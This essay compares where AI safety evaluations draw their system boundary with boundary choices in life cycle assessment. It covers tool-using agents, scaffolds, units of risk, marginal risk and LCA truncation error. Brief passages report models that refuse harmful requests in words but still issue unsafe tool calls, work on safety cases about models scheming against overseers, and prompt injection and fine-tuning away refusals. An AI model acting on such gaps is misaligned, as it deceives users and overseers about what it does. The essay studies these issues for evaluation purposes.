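# How the system boundary of an AI safety evaluation changes its conclusions

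## What a system boundary is

An AI safety evaluation is a test or set of tests for judging whether an AI system could cause harm. Evaluators have to decide how much of the system to test. They can send prompts to a language model and score its replies, or also include the software around the model, the tools it can operate, the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. The system boundary is the line between what an evaluation includes and what it leaves out. The term comes from life cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised method for adding up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. LCA analysts have argued for decades over where to draw the boundary.

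Suppose a bank is testing an AI assistant before offering it to customers. A tester asks the assistant to wire money out of a client's account without the required approval, and it declines. The assistant is not yet connected to the payment system, so it could not have sent the money even if it had agreed. The refusal is evidence about how the assistant replies to such a request, but the tester has not yet learned whether it would refrain from making the transfer if it had a working tool for it.

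Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran this comparison on five language models. They wrote matched versions of each harmful request, some for plain chat and some for a setting where the model could make tool calls, which are structured requests to take an action such as sending money or opening a file. One of their finance tools starts a wire transfer. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. In one run, a model wrote that it could not pull a patient's full record without a proper access request, but issued the call to retrieve the record in the same turn. The tool versions were also worded differently, since they mentioned the tools, so access to the tools may not explain the whole gap. The results still show that a refusal in chat is not enough to infer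 that a model would refuse to start the transfer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reaches the same practical conclusion, that a written refusal does not prove the model withheld the call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, also point out that a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs, whereas people can filter or ignore a harmful sentence.

Widening the boundary can also make an assistant look safer. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab announced in the same week that outside AI agents cannot move their customers' money, though authorised connectors may still read balances. If the block works, an outside agent's attempt to transfer money at one of these banks will fail. A test that includes only a model and a mock transfer tool would record the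 attempt but not show that the bank would block it.

### What evaluators try to find out

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes model safety evaluations, which score the outputs of a model alone, from contextual safety evaluations, which look at effects on people's behaviour, on their decisions or on connected systems. Suppose an evaluator is worried that a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon. The evaluator can quiz the model on laboratory protocols. This is a model-level evaluation, in which the evaluator sends prompts to a model and scores the replies, with no tools, users or deployment around it. The evaluator can also recruit volunteers, give only some of them the model, and compare how long they take to draw up a plan. Both tests are proxies, since nobody carries out the attack, but the second has a wider system boundary that includes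 the model's users. A model might do very well on the quiz and still give the volunteers nothing they could not have found online.

An evaluator may also want to learn about a system's capabilities or its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as something a system can do and a propensity as something it tends to do. For the bank's assistant, the ability to fill in a valid wire transfer would be a capability, and a tendency to do so when a customer asks it to skip the approval would be a propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) further distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A system can have a capability and fail to display it in a test, so a failed test is direct evidence only about performance.

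Evaluators have mostly measured capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the usual propensity measures as little more than averages of some bias or tendency, and attributes this to the lack of a good formal model. Propensities are difficult to measure partly because more is not always better. An assistant can be too willing to move money or too cautious to pay the rent, whereas a more capable assistant should do at least as well on a capability test. Romero and colleagues therefore give each test question a band on a scale from −3 to +3. A system should give the desired answer if its propensity falls inside the band and fail if it falls on either side.

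When a system includes tools, it is harder to separate a model's capability from its propensity. Command R 7B, one of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, made unsafe calls on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every call it made on those requests was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40 percent of harmless requests, against 83 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, so its low score partly reflects how seldom it uses tools. A later version that was better at using tools could plausibly do more harm with the same propensity.

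### The layers around a model

One way to picture an AI system is as a set of boxes, each inside the next, with the model in the middle.

| Layer | What it contains | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, meaning its weights | The language model that the bank licenses |
| Scaffold | Software that manages the model's prompts, memory, steps and calls to other models | The bank's standing instructions and the code that keeps track of a conversation |
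| Tools | Functions the model can call to act or to fetch information | Balance lookup, wire transfer |
| Users | The people who make requests and act on the answers | Customers, bank staff, the occasional fraudster |
| Deployment | The tasks, safeguards and organisation around everything else | Transfer limits, approval rules, a fraud team |

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, compress the picture into a line of notation:

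B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M the model's weights, S the scaffold and C the deployment context. Their S includes prompts, memory, document retrieval, the user interface and the tools, so the scaffold and tool rows of the table both belong to S. The user and deployment rows belong to C. Tools are still worth separating from the rest of the scaffold, because a tester can add them with almost no other scaffolding. Gupta and colleagues did this by giving each model a set of tool definitions but no planning module or memory.

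The notation is shorthand for a dependence, since nobody can write out f and compute it. Vishwarupe and colleagues show why it is useful with a thought experiment in which two clinics run the same model. One clinic passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other wraps the model in a scaffold that makes it collect the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the bare system answers, while the wrapped system points out what patient information is missing and makes no recommendation until it has it. M is identical in both clinics but B differs, so a patient cannot learn which behaviour to expect from tests of M alone. To infer B from M, an evaluator has to fix S and C as they will be in use, or have reason to think that they make no difference. Whether a model can be called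 safe apart from any system is a separate question.

An evaluator cannot measure each layer once and add up the effects, because a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three frontier models in four scaffolds and scored how well the answers helped users check them. A scaffold with explicit instructions to support checking raised one model's score to the top of the scale but left another's unchanged.

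### Life cycle assessment of a carrier bag

In LCA, the object at the centre of the system is a product. *LCA of grocery carrier bags* (Bisinella, Albizzati and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, assessed the reusable bags sold in Danish supermarkets. The bags differed in volume, weight and how much they could carry, so comparing them one for one would have been unfair. Shoppers use a bag to get groceries from the shop to the home, so the analyst first fixes an amount of that service and then works out the environmental impact of providing it with each bag. This fixed amount is called the functional unit, and the analyst scales all results to it.

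The choice of unit can decide the answer. *Life cycle assessment of supermarket carrierbags* (2011), a British government study, compared bags available in 2006. As the trade news site FoodBev reported, a sturdier plastic "bag for life" needs four uses before its carbon footprint falls below that of a lightweight bag used once, and a heavier woven plastic bag needs eleven. If making and disposing of a bag has a footprint of p, and the bag makes n trips, the footprint per trip is p/n. The lightweight bag therefore has the smallest footprint per bag, but which bag has the smallest footprint per trip depends on how often the shopper reuses each one.

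Bisinella and colleagues included production, distribution, use and disposal within their system boundary. They left out litter, although they name it among the environmental concerns about plastic bags. The British study also left it out, and *Single-use plastic bags and their alternatives*, a United Nations Environment Programme review of such assessments, lists it as an issue for future studies. Someone who worries mainly about plastic in the sea will not find an answer in even a careful comparison of carbon footprints.

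Analysts still have to follow the supply chain inside the boundary. The plastic comes from a chemical plant, the plant uses steel pumps, and the steelworks buys electricity, lorries and insurance. ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), an amendment to the main international standard for LCA, has analysts set the boundary by criteria for which processes belong inside it. In practice, a cut-off rule helps them decide where to stop by defining which parts of the system are small enough to leave out. For instance, a rule might exclude every input below one percent of the product's mass.

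Suh (2004), in *Materials and energy flows in industry and ecosystem networks*, is sceptical of such rules. A process with a small mass can still have a large environmental impact, services such as insurance have no mass, and many small omissions can add up to a large one. The rules are also somewhat circular, because the analyst has to declare a process negligible before measuring it. The difference between the result at the chosen boundary and the result at a complete one is called the truncation error, which analysts estimate using accounts of the whole economy. Suh reports that in such estimates the excluded processes can contribute as much as the included ones, in which case the study has counted only half of the burden.

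### Stopping in a chain with no natural end

The carrier bag can't have a complete boundary because, as Suh argues, practically every process in a modern economy has some link to every other. Its supply chain spreads over the world economy and loops back on itself, since steelworks need machines that are themselves made of steel. The effects of an AI system are just as open-ended. The assistant sends the money and the recipient spends it, or a customer who got bad advice passes it on to a friend. Evaluators have to stop somewhere, and LCA is worth looking at because its analysts have had to defend their stopping points in public and have measured how much some of them leave out. Where they stop can even change which of two products gets the better result.

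Both fields can describe what lies beyond the boundary as upstream or downstream. Upstream means whatever feeds into the part under study, and downstream means whatever follows from it. For a bag in a shopper's hand, the oil well and the plastics factory are upstream and the incinerator is downstream. For a model's reply, training and any document the model has just read are upstream, while the tool call, the transfer and the customer's next decision are downstream. When a model works in steps, a tool's result can be both, because it follows from one call and becomes input to the next.

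Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply LCA to AI models themselves, to count energy use and environmental impact, and their sums show what happens when an analyst ignores the upstream side. With one batch of requests as the functional unit, they calculate its cost in roughly this way:

C = R + E × (t / L) + T / N

R is the burden of running the batch. E is the burden of manufacturing the hardware, L is the hardware's working life, and t is the part of that life that the job takes up. T is the burden of experiments and training, which the developer spreads over the N requests that the model serves in its lifetime. An analyst who meters only the running computer reports R and omits the other two terms. Similarly, estimates of the water that language models consume have differed by orders of magnitude, partly because only some analysts counted water used away from the data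 centre.

Every term in that sum is positive, so leaving one out can only lower the total. This is usually true in LCA, and it makes truncation error fairly tractable because an incomplete result is normally an underestimate. An exception occurs when a discarded bag yields material or energy. Bisinella and colleagues subtract the emissions that someone else would have caused by producing that material or energy, so an analyst who left out this step would overstate the burden.

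In AI safety the exception is common. An evaluator who leaves out a transfer tool misses a danger, one who leaves out an approval rule misses a protection, and it is often impossible to tell in advance which omission matters more, because B is not a sum. Sometimes a single layer changes one measure of risk but not another. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six frontier models with and without software that checks each tool call against a policy, blocks forbidden calls and strips personal details from what the tools return. With the software on, all six models leaked less personal information but attempted forbidden calls about as often. A tester who left out this layer would have overstated the leaks but got the attempts about right.

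## Stating the claim and mapping the system it covers

The right boundary depends on the claim, so it helps to write the claim down before choosing what to test. A tester can leave out the software that blocks forbidden tool calls when reporting how often a model attempts them, but has to include it before telling customers that their money is safe.

For the bank's assistant, "the model is safe" is too vague to test. A better claim is "Over a year of use, customers will not lose money through transfers they did not authorise", which specifies a harm, the people exposed to it and a period. It also puts the payment system, the approval rules and the fraudsters inside the boundary. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place this work at the start of risk management. An organisation defines the system's purpose, boundaries, operating conditions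 and likely users, then considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Specialists can miss this step too. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) to show that a model could not scheme, meaning covertly work against its overseers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the safety case did not make clear whether the "AI model" was the language model alone or also included scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. It limited the argument to internal deployment but gave few details about which teams would use the model, or for what. A model that cannot scheme within one conversation might be able to with long-term memory, so readers need to know whether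 the conclusion covers a model with that memory.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email asks the recipient to click on a link or open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model is never given, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They argue that largely the same is true of biological weapons, because most of what an attacker would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, and a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineers. The outside defences they suggest include email scanners and lists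 of blocked web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mostly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads). They exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally also exempted intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model lacks information about whether the person pictured has consented.

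Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agrees with much of the essay, including that many safety measures belong in the surrounding system or the deployment. But O'Keefe thinks intervening on the model itself sometimes makes sense, and objects to blanket statements that rule this out.

The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where one can assess safety, while O'Keefe asks where one can improve it. Training a model to refuse requests for malware may well prevent some harm, even if nobody can work out how much without knowing who is asking and what other help they have. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), which follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, takes the compatible position that safety is a property of the whole system, but that restricting one component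 can contribute to it without establishing it. The remaining dispute is over how much one can achieve by working on the model, which seems to depend on who controls everything else.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, modify and run them. The developer then controls neither the scaffold nor the deployment context, and other people can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples, until it stops refusing. A claim that the release will not help criminals write malware therefore covers every system that someone could build from those weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example. If users can get round a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further.

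Narayanan and Kapoor are right that, in this case, testing the published model's refusals shows very little. But one of the outside defences they favour is missing, because the developer cannot monitor users' accounts for misuse. This strengthens O'Keefe's point, since the weights are the one thing the developer can still change before release. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data may protect for longer than teaching refusals, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. The most useful tests would measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and given it good tools.

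The bank chooses its customer-service assistant's scaffold, tools and transfer limits, and it can read every conversation, so it can make a claim about one configuration and test it. A model that a fraudster can talk into attempting a transfer may be acceptable if the payment system requires an approval that the model cannot supply. The model's behaviour matters more when it gives advice, since a customer may act on a bad answer before another part of the system can catch it. The claim may also become outdated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that companies often depend on models that another company maintains and may update outside their control, so the assistant may be running on a different model a month after it passed the test.

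### What each level of evidence supports

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose matching each claim to evidence from the same level, and they distinguish four levels.

| Level | What the evaluator examines | A matching claim about the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What training has built into the weights | Its developer trained it to refuse fraudulent requests |
| Response | Replies to fixed inputs | It declines nearly all of a set of written fraud requests |
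| Interaction | Conduct over several turns with a user | It asks which account the customer means when a request is ambiguous |
| Deployment | The system at work under an organisation's policies and oversight | Customers do not lose money through unauthorised transfers |

Most tests that people call model-level evaluations produce evidence at the response level, because they score replies to a fixed set of prompts.

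Their central argument, which they call a non-identifiability argument, is that testing the model alone cannot distinguish between the two clinics that run it in different scaffolds. The argument is sound but modest. Testers cannot infer the exact behaviour of a deployed system from a model test, but they can still narrow the possibilities. If a model cannot write a working exploit in any scaffold that skilled testers can build, the clinics probably need not worry about exploits. How much scaffolds change behaviour in practice is an empirical question, and Vishwarupe and colleagues offer two studies of it.

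The first is an audit in which two trained coders read the papers and documentation behind 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, HELM and SafetyBench. They scored each benchmark on eight aspects of interaction, giving 0 for no measurement, 1 for partial coverage and 2 for explicit measurement. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for verification support, which means helping users check an answer. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, scored 1 for letting users steer how the model works, and the rest scored 0. Realistic data did not guarantee coverage. WildBench takes its tasks from over a million real conversations but scores a single reply to each task against a checklist.

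The audit cannot show how any system behaves, because the coders recorded what benchmarks score and ran no models. An assistant might be excellent at helping users check its answers, and none of the 16 benchmarks would measure it. The uniform zeros are also partly due to a strict rule. One coder gave HELM a 1 for its explanation metrics, but the final score was 0 because those metrics serve researchers rather than users. The eight aspects come largely from research on human–computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different set would have produced a different audit. It is fair to conclude that a reader can learn almost nothing from these benchmark scores about whether users can check the answers.

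The second study did run models. Vishwarupe and colleagues put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to each of three models in four scaffolds, which makes 180 transcripts. Each scaffold was just a different set of standing instructions. One was plain, one told the model to clarify the request first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to state its uncertainty, its assumptions and ways to check the answer. Two coders who did not know which scaffold lay behind a transcript scored it from 0 to 2, and the lower score stood wherever they differed. These are the average scores for verification support on the 12 questions that left out information the model needed:

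| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the checking instructions, all 12 of Claude's answers received full marks, while GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama scored best with the plain instructions, but with so few transcripts, the differences between its scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063). A bank that changed models but kept its scaffold could therefore lose a protection without noticing. However, the experiment is small, and the instructions in the last scaffold match exactly what the coders reward. It also involved no real users, so it does not show that anyone checked an answer or avoided a mistake.

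The same table raises a problem for another of their proposals, that evidence at one level gives only an upper bound for claims at higher levels. If the bound applies to scores, Claude is a counterexample, because it scored 0.42 with the plain scaffold and 2.00 with another. Tests of a nearly bare model can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Their reporting template, in which authors name the level and configuration behind each claim, does not depend on the bound.

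*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares models on multiple-choice radiology questions under different deployment conditions, such as answering from memory or with evidence provided. The condition accounted for more of the variation in high-risk errors than the model family did. In one condition, though, the people who wrote the evidence knew the correct answer. Hospitals couldn't arrange that, so the best results are an upper limit on what they could expect.

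### Mapping components and who controls them

After stating the claim, an evaluator needs to know which parts of the system could make it false and who can change those parts. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how effects build up as components feed into one another along a supply chain.

Neumann and Singh imagine a company that offers its staff a mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside classifier labels the case a mental health crisis, the company's server passes on a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply to match, so a moment of stress becomes a formal report. Testing the language model alone might show only a sensible response to a crisis, while testing the whole application might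 reveal the overreaction but not its cause. Neumann and Singh ran no experiment, so the example explains how such a cascade could happen but not how often one does.

An evaluator can build a map by following one request from the user to its final effect and noting, for each component, what it does and who controls it. Neumann and Singh list several kinds of effect to look for. A component can add information, change how the model processes it, bring in a user's personal details, block material or alter how the answer looks. A map of the bank's assistant might start like this:

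| Component | Who controls it | Possible effect on a transfer request |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Model provider | Refuses, complies or misreads the request |
| Standing instructions | Bank | Tell the model when to ask for approval |
| Saved preferences | Customer | Fill in a usual payee or account |
| Retrieved documents | Bank staff and outside authors | Add facts, or instructions that an attacker has planted |
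| Fraud classifier | Outside vendor | Flags the request or lets it through |
| Payment system | Bank | Sends, delays or rejects the money |

Control and visibility often go together. The bank can read its own instructions but perhaps not the rules inside the vendor's classifier, and the model provider may see the prompts without learning whether any money moved. Neumann and Singh argue that usually nobody can observe the whole chain. The map should therefore mark the components the evaluator knows about but could not inspect, or readers may assume someone tested them.

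The path can also change from one request to the next. A classifier's result may determine which component runs next, and an agent may pick its tools during the task. A map that an evaluator draws in advance is therefore a hypothesis to check against logs of real runs. The map's level of detail also depends on the evaluator's access. An outside auditor may see a content filter as a single component, while its maker sees a model, several filters and a queue for human review.

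So far the map begins with the customer's request, but an LCA analyst would continue upstream to the mine. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue that AI audits, impact assessments and certificates concentrate on harms at or after the point of use, especially harms to individuals. They say these methods generally leave out the mining of materials for chips, the energy used in training, the poorly protected workers who label data, and developers' use of personal data and creative work without permission. Over 70 percent of the world's cobalt is mined in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where more than 40,000 of the workers are children, by one estimate that Thomas and colleagues cite.

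One objection is that laptops and search engines share many of AI's supply chains, so these harms are not specific to AI. Thomas and colleagues reply that this is a reason to adapt the checks that other industries already use. Whether an evaluation should include the harms still depends on its claim. A bank that advertises its assistant as ethical invites questions about cobalt and data labelling, but a bank that claims only to prevent unauthorised transfers does not. Some upstream choices matter to both kinds of claim. For example, collecting too much personal data can wrong people at the time and raise the risk that a deployed system will infer private facts about them.

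### Choosing a unit of risk

In LCA, the functional unit lets an analyst compare products that provide the same service. Risk needs a unit too, because a failure rate per request can be misleading when systems make different numbers of requests. Let p be the chance that one tool call is harmful, and n the number of calls in a task. If the calls fail independently, the chance of at least one harmful call in the task is

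P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one assistant has a p of 0.1 percent and needs 20 calls to complete a task, so its P is about 2 percent. A second assistant has a p of 0.2 percent but needs only five calls, so its P is about 1 percent. The second assistant is safer per task even though it is less safe per call. Customers want the task done and do not care how many calls it takes, so the completed task is the fairer unit of comparison here, much as the shopping trip is when comparing carrier bags.

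Small failure rates add up over a year. A customer who asks the first assistant to do 50 tasks a year sets off 1,000 calls, with a 63 percent chance that at least one is harmful. If the bank has 100,000 such customers, it should expect about 100,000 harmful calls a year. This average holds even if the failures are not independent, but they may then happen all at once. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all act unsafely because of the same fault. A bank could likewise go a year with few harmful calls and then lose a great deal in one afternoon, so a yearly average should come with an estimate of how much harm could occur on a bad day.

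For misuse, the user or account is often a better unit than the request. Narayanan and Kapoor note that investigators can judge an account from hundreds of queries, which provide far more evidence than any single query. A phishing campaign might consist entirely of requests that look harmless, so the measured rate of harmful requests would be zero. For published weights, the developer cannot count requests or users. An evaluator can still estimate the chance that an attempt at some crime succeeds with the model's help, but to estimate harm per year, the evaluator must also estimate how many people will try. None of these units accounts for severity, so the evaluator also has to record how much harm each failure does.

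### Total risk and marginal risk

LCA analysts also choose between two kinds of accounting. Attributional accounting assigns a product its share of existing burdens, while consequential accounting estimates how burdens would change because of a decision. Suppose a country gets half its electricity from dams with almost no emissions and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. An attributional analyst would assign a new factory the average, 200 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the dams are already running at full capacity, gas has to supply all the extra power, so a consequential analyst would assign the factory 400 grams. Both figures can be correct, and the choice of method has been central to a long dispute over biofuels.

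The nearest counterpart in AI safety is the choice between total risk and marginal risk, which is the risk with a system minus the risk without it. Suppose the bank's staff misdirect 50 payments a year and an assistant that replaces them would misdirect 30. The assistant's total risk is 30 misdirected payments a year, and its marginal risk is −20. A manager deciding whether to install it needs the marginal figure, but the bank would still have to compensate 30 customers. The marginal figure also requires a wider boundary, because it depends on the errors of staff who would no longer be part of the system.

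Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using marginal risk to make decisions about releasing models, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and non-AI technologies. Using a framework they developed with others, they judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the production of non-consensual intimate images. Both judgements concern models from early 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

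*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out how to make such a comparison. Analysts divide a scenario into steps and first estimate each one without language models, using historical rates, case studies and experts. They then estimate how much risk the models add. This works less well for scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, because those have no non-AI baseline to subtract. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

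The hardest part is choosing the baseline. It could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' models, or a world that also includes the developer's own earlier models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each model with existing models could let the overall risk grow exponentially. If every release raises the risk by 10 percent over the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its original level.

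Competition makes this worse. Under its safety framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cautions that if developers also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

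A developer deciding whether to publish weights can reduce the problem by fixing the baseline at a stated date and reporting total risk beside the marginal figure, so that successive increases remain visible. The comparison will still need updating. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a baseline comparison on release day does not settle how much harm people could do with the model later.

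## How life cycle assessment measures what a boundary leaves out

An evaluator who has stated a claim and mapped the system behind it will usually find parts of the system that nobody has time to test. Life cycle assessment (LCA) analysts have the same problem with supply chains, but they can estimate how much the parts they left out would have added to the result. They disagree about whether including that estimate makes the result more accurate.

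### The cut-off criteria in ISO 14044

ISO 14044 (ISO, 2006), the main LCA standard, names three criteria for deciding which inputs to include: mass, energy and environmental significance. Under the mass criterion, the analyst picks a percentage and includes the inputs that together make up more than that share of the material going into the product. The energy criterion works the same way. The environmental criterion adds inputs that matter for a particular reason, such as a light but toxic additive. ISO warns that an analyst who looks only at mass may omit something important. It lets the analyst choose the percentages, although some other standards fix them. If the study will support a public claim that one product is better than another, the analyst must apply all three criteria.

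ISO's wording for mass and energy is cumulative, which makes a large difference. Suppose a few large flows make up 52 percent of a product's footprint, and sixty small flows make up 0.8 percent each. If an analyst drops every flow below 1 percent, the analysis leaves out all sixty small flows, which total 60 × 0.8 = 48 percent of the footprint. If the analyst instead adds flows from the largest down until they cover 95 percent of the total, 54 of the sixty small flows must be included.

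The cumulative rule mostly solves the adding-up problem, but only if the analyst knows the total. Otherwise the rule is still circular, as Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004) object in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches*, because nobody can guarantee that an unassessed process is negligible. An analyst can weigh a carrier bag to find its total mass, but has no similar way to measure its total carbon footprint. To know that the included flows make up 95 percent of that footprint, the analyst would already need a figure for the other 5 percent.

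ISO partly deals with this by making the boundary provisional. Analysts start with the data they have, run a sensitivity analysis to see how much each input affects the result, and then revise the boundary. They also have to report how the cut-off affected the outcome. This works for inputs that analysts can at least roughly estimate, but it will not identify a supplier they never thought of.

### Tracing a purchase through the economy

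To estimate the parts that nobody has assessed, analysts use input-output tables from economics, which list how much each industry bought from every other industry in a year. Almost every country publishes one. The economist Wassily Leontief published the first large study of this kind in 1936. The tables cover the insurers, caterers and advertising agencies that engineers tend to forget, but they group very different firms into broad sectors.

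Let A be the table rewritten as purchases per dollar of output, so that the entry in row i and column j is the value of industry i's product that industry j uses up in making one dollar's worth of its own. Let y be a list of what consumers buy, and x the total output that all the industries need to produce in order to supply it. They have to produce y itself and also everything they use up along the way, which is Ax:

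x = y + Ax

Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. For an ordinary number a between 0 and 1, 1/(1 − a) equals 1 + a + a² + …, and the matrix version expands in the same way:

x = y + Ay + A²y + A³y + …

Each term is one tier of the supply chain. Tier 0 is the product itself, Ay is what its makers bought, A²y is what their suppliers bought, and so on without end. If b lists the emissions per dollar of each industry's output, the product's complete footprint is bx. An analyst who stops after tier n loses all the later terms, which add up to Aⁿ⁺¹x. The truncation error, as a share of the complete footprint, is therefore

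Tₙ = bAⁿ⁺¹x / bx

Suppose an economy has only two industries, manufacturing and energy. To make a dollar of output, each buys 20 cents of manufactured goods and 30 cents of energy. Manufacturing emits 1 kg of carbon dioxide per dollar of output, and energy emits 2 kg. When a customer spends $100 on manufactured goods, the factory emits 100 kg. The factory also buys $20 of goods and $30 of energy, and producing those emits 20 + 60 = 80 kg. Its suppliers in turn buy $10 of goods and $15 of energy, which adds 40 kg, and each further tier adds half as much as the one before. The Leontief inverse gives the total output across all tiers directly. It is $140 of goods and $60 of energy, so the complete footprint is 140 + 120 = 260 kg.

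| Analyst stops after | Counted for $100 of goods | Missing | Counted for $100 of energy | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 100 kg | 62% | 200 kg | 44% |
| Tier 1 | 180 kg | 31% | 280 kg | 22% |
| Tier 2 | 220 kg | 15% | 320 kg | 11% |
| Tier 3 | 240 kg | 8% | 340 kg | 6% |
| Never | 260 kg | 0% | 360 kg | 0% |

The energy result is more complete at every tier because the power station emits more of energy's footprint directly. An analyst who applies the same stopping rule to two products can therefore leave out different shares of their footprints, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose a shopkeeper can keep a shop warm for one winter with $100 of disposable draught-proofing, which is a manufactured good, or with $65 of extra energy. At tier 0 the draught-proofing looks better, at 100 kg against 130 kg. With the whole supply chain included, it is worse, at 260 kg against 234 kg.

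### Estimates based on tiers

Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, found that the truncation error varies with the product and can be on the order of 50 percent. Lenzen's companion chapter, *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, reports from Australian data that even an analyst who follows every path to the second tier, about 10,000 chains of inputs, typically captures only 50 to 80 percent of the energy that goes into a product. Electricity generation is the exception, reaching acceptable completeness after about 100 direct suppliers. Lenzen warns that assessments of a plastic bottle and a glass bottle may not be comparable even if both stop at the same tier.

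Suh, whose thesis reprints the 2004 paper, describes a similar calculation for 135 industries. If analysts ignored everything from the third tier on, they would miss more than half of the total in 31 percent of those industries. Suh admits that it is a rather strong assumption that all analysts stop at the second tier. Many LCA databases now use matrix arithmetic much like the calculation above, which covers endless loops in supply chains, but only among the processes in the database. A database with no entry for insurance, for example, leaves insurance out at every tier. Estimates based on tiers probably overstate the error of a study that uses such a database, and they measure the effect of missing tiers rather than missing processes.

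Input-output tables also contain errors. Lenzen estimates the error in a single entry at mostly 20 to 80 percent, but the error in a product's total energy at only about 10 to 20 percent. Random errors in many entries partly cancel in the total. Truncation errors can't cancel, since every omission lowers the total. This is the main statistical argument for filling gaps with coarse data. Lenzen concludes that for services, raw materials and the later stages of manufacturing, an input-output estimate is preferable even to a process analysis that reaches the third tier.

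That comparison concerns energy, where the data are fairly good. Other environmental statistics are much patchier than the financial ones, so a table can cover every industry and still miss most of a pollutant. Suh cites an estimate that American oil and gas extraction alone released 1,700 times as much barium as the national inventory of toxic releases recorded for the whole country.

In *Truncation error estimates in process life cycle assessment using input-output analysis*, Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) ran different models of truncation on the same input-output data. Their modelling choices significantly changed the estimated error, as did the absence of service industries from process databases. The "complete" system that an analyst compares a study with is itself a model, so the claim that LCA misses half of a product's footprint needs a good deal of qualification.

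They also found that making the cut-off stricter had only a limited effect on the error. *Many a mickle makes a muckle*, an earlier conference summary by Ward, Minx and colleagues, reports results for carbon dioxide in an American table with over 400 sectors. Neglecting particular sectors could produce errors of up to 20 percent, and varying the threshold rules raised estimates by 10 percentage points on average. The limited effect of a stricter threshold makes sense, because it can only act on flows that the analyst has already listed, and contributions from far upstream tend to be numerous and tiny. Ward and colleagues suggest using input-output data to find the large upstream contributions, so that analysts can collect better data on them.

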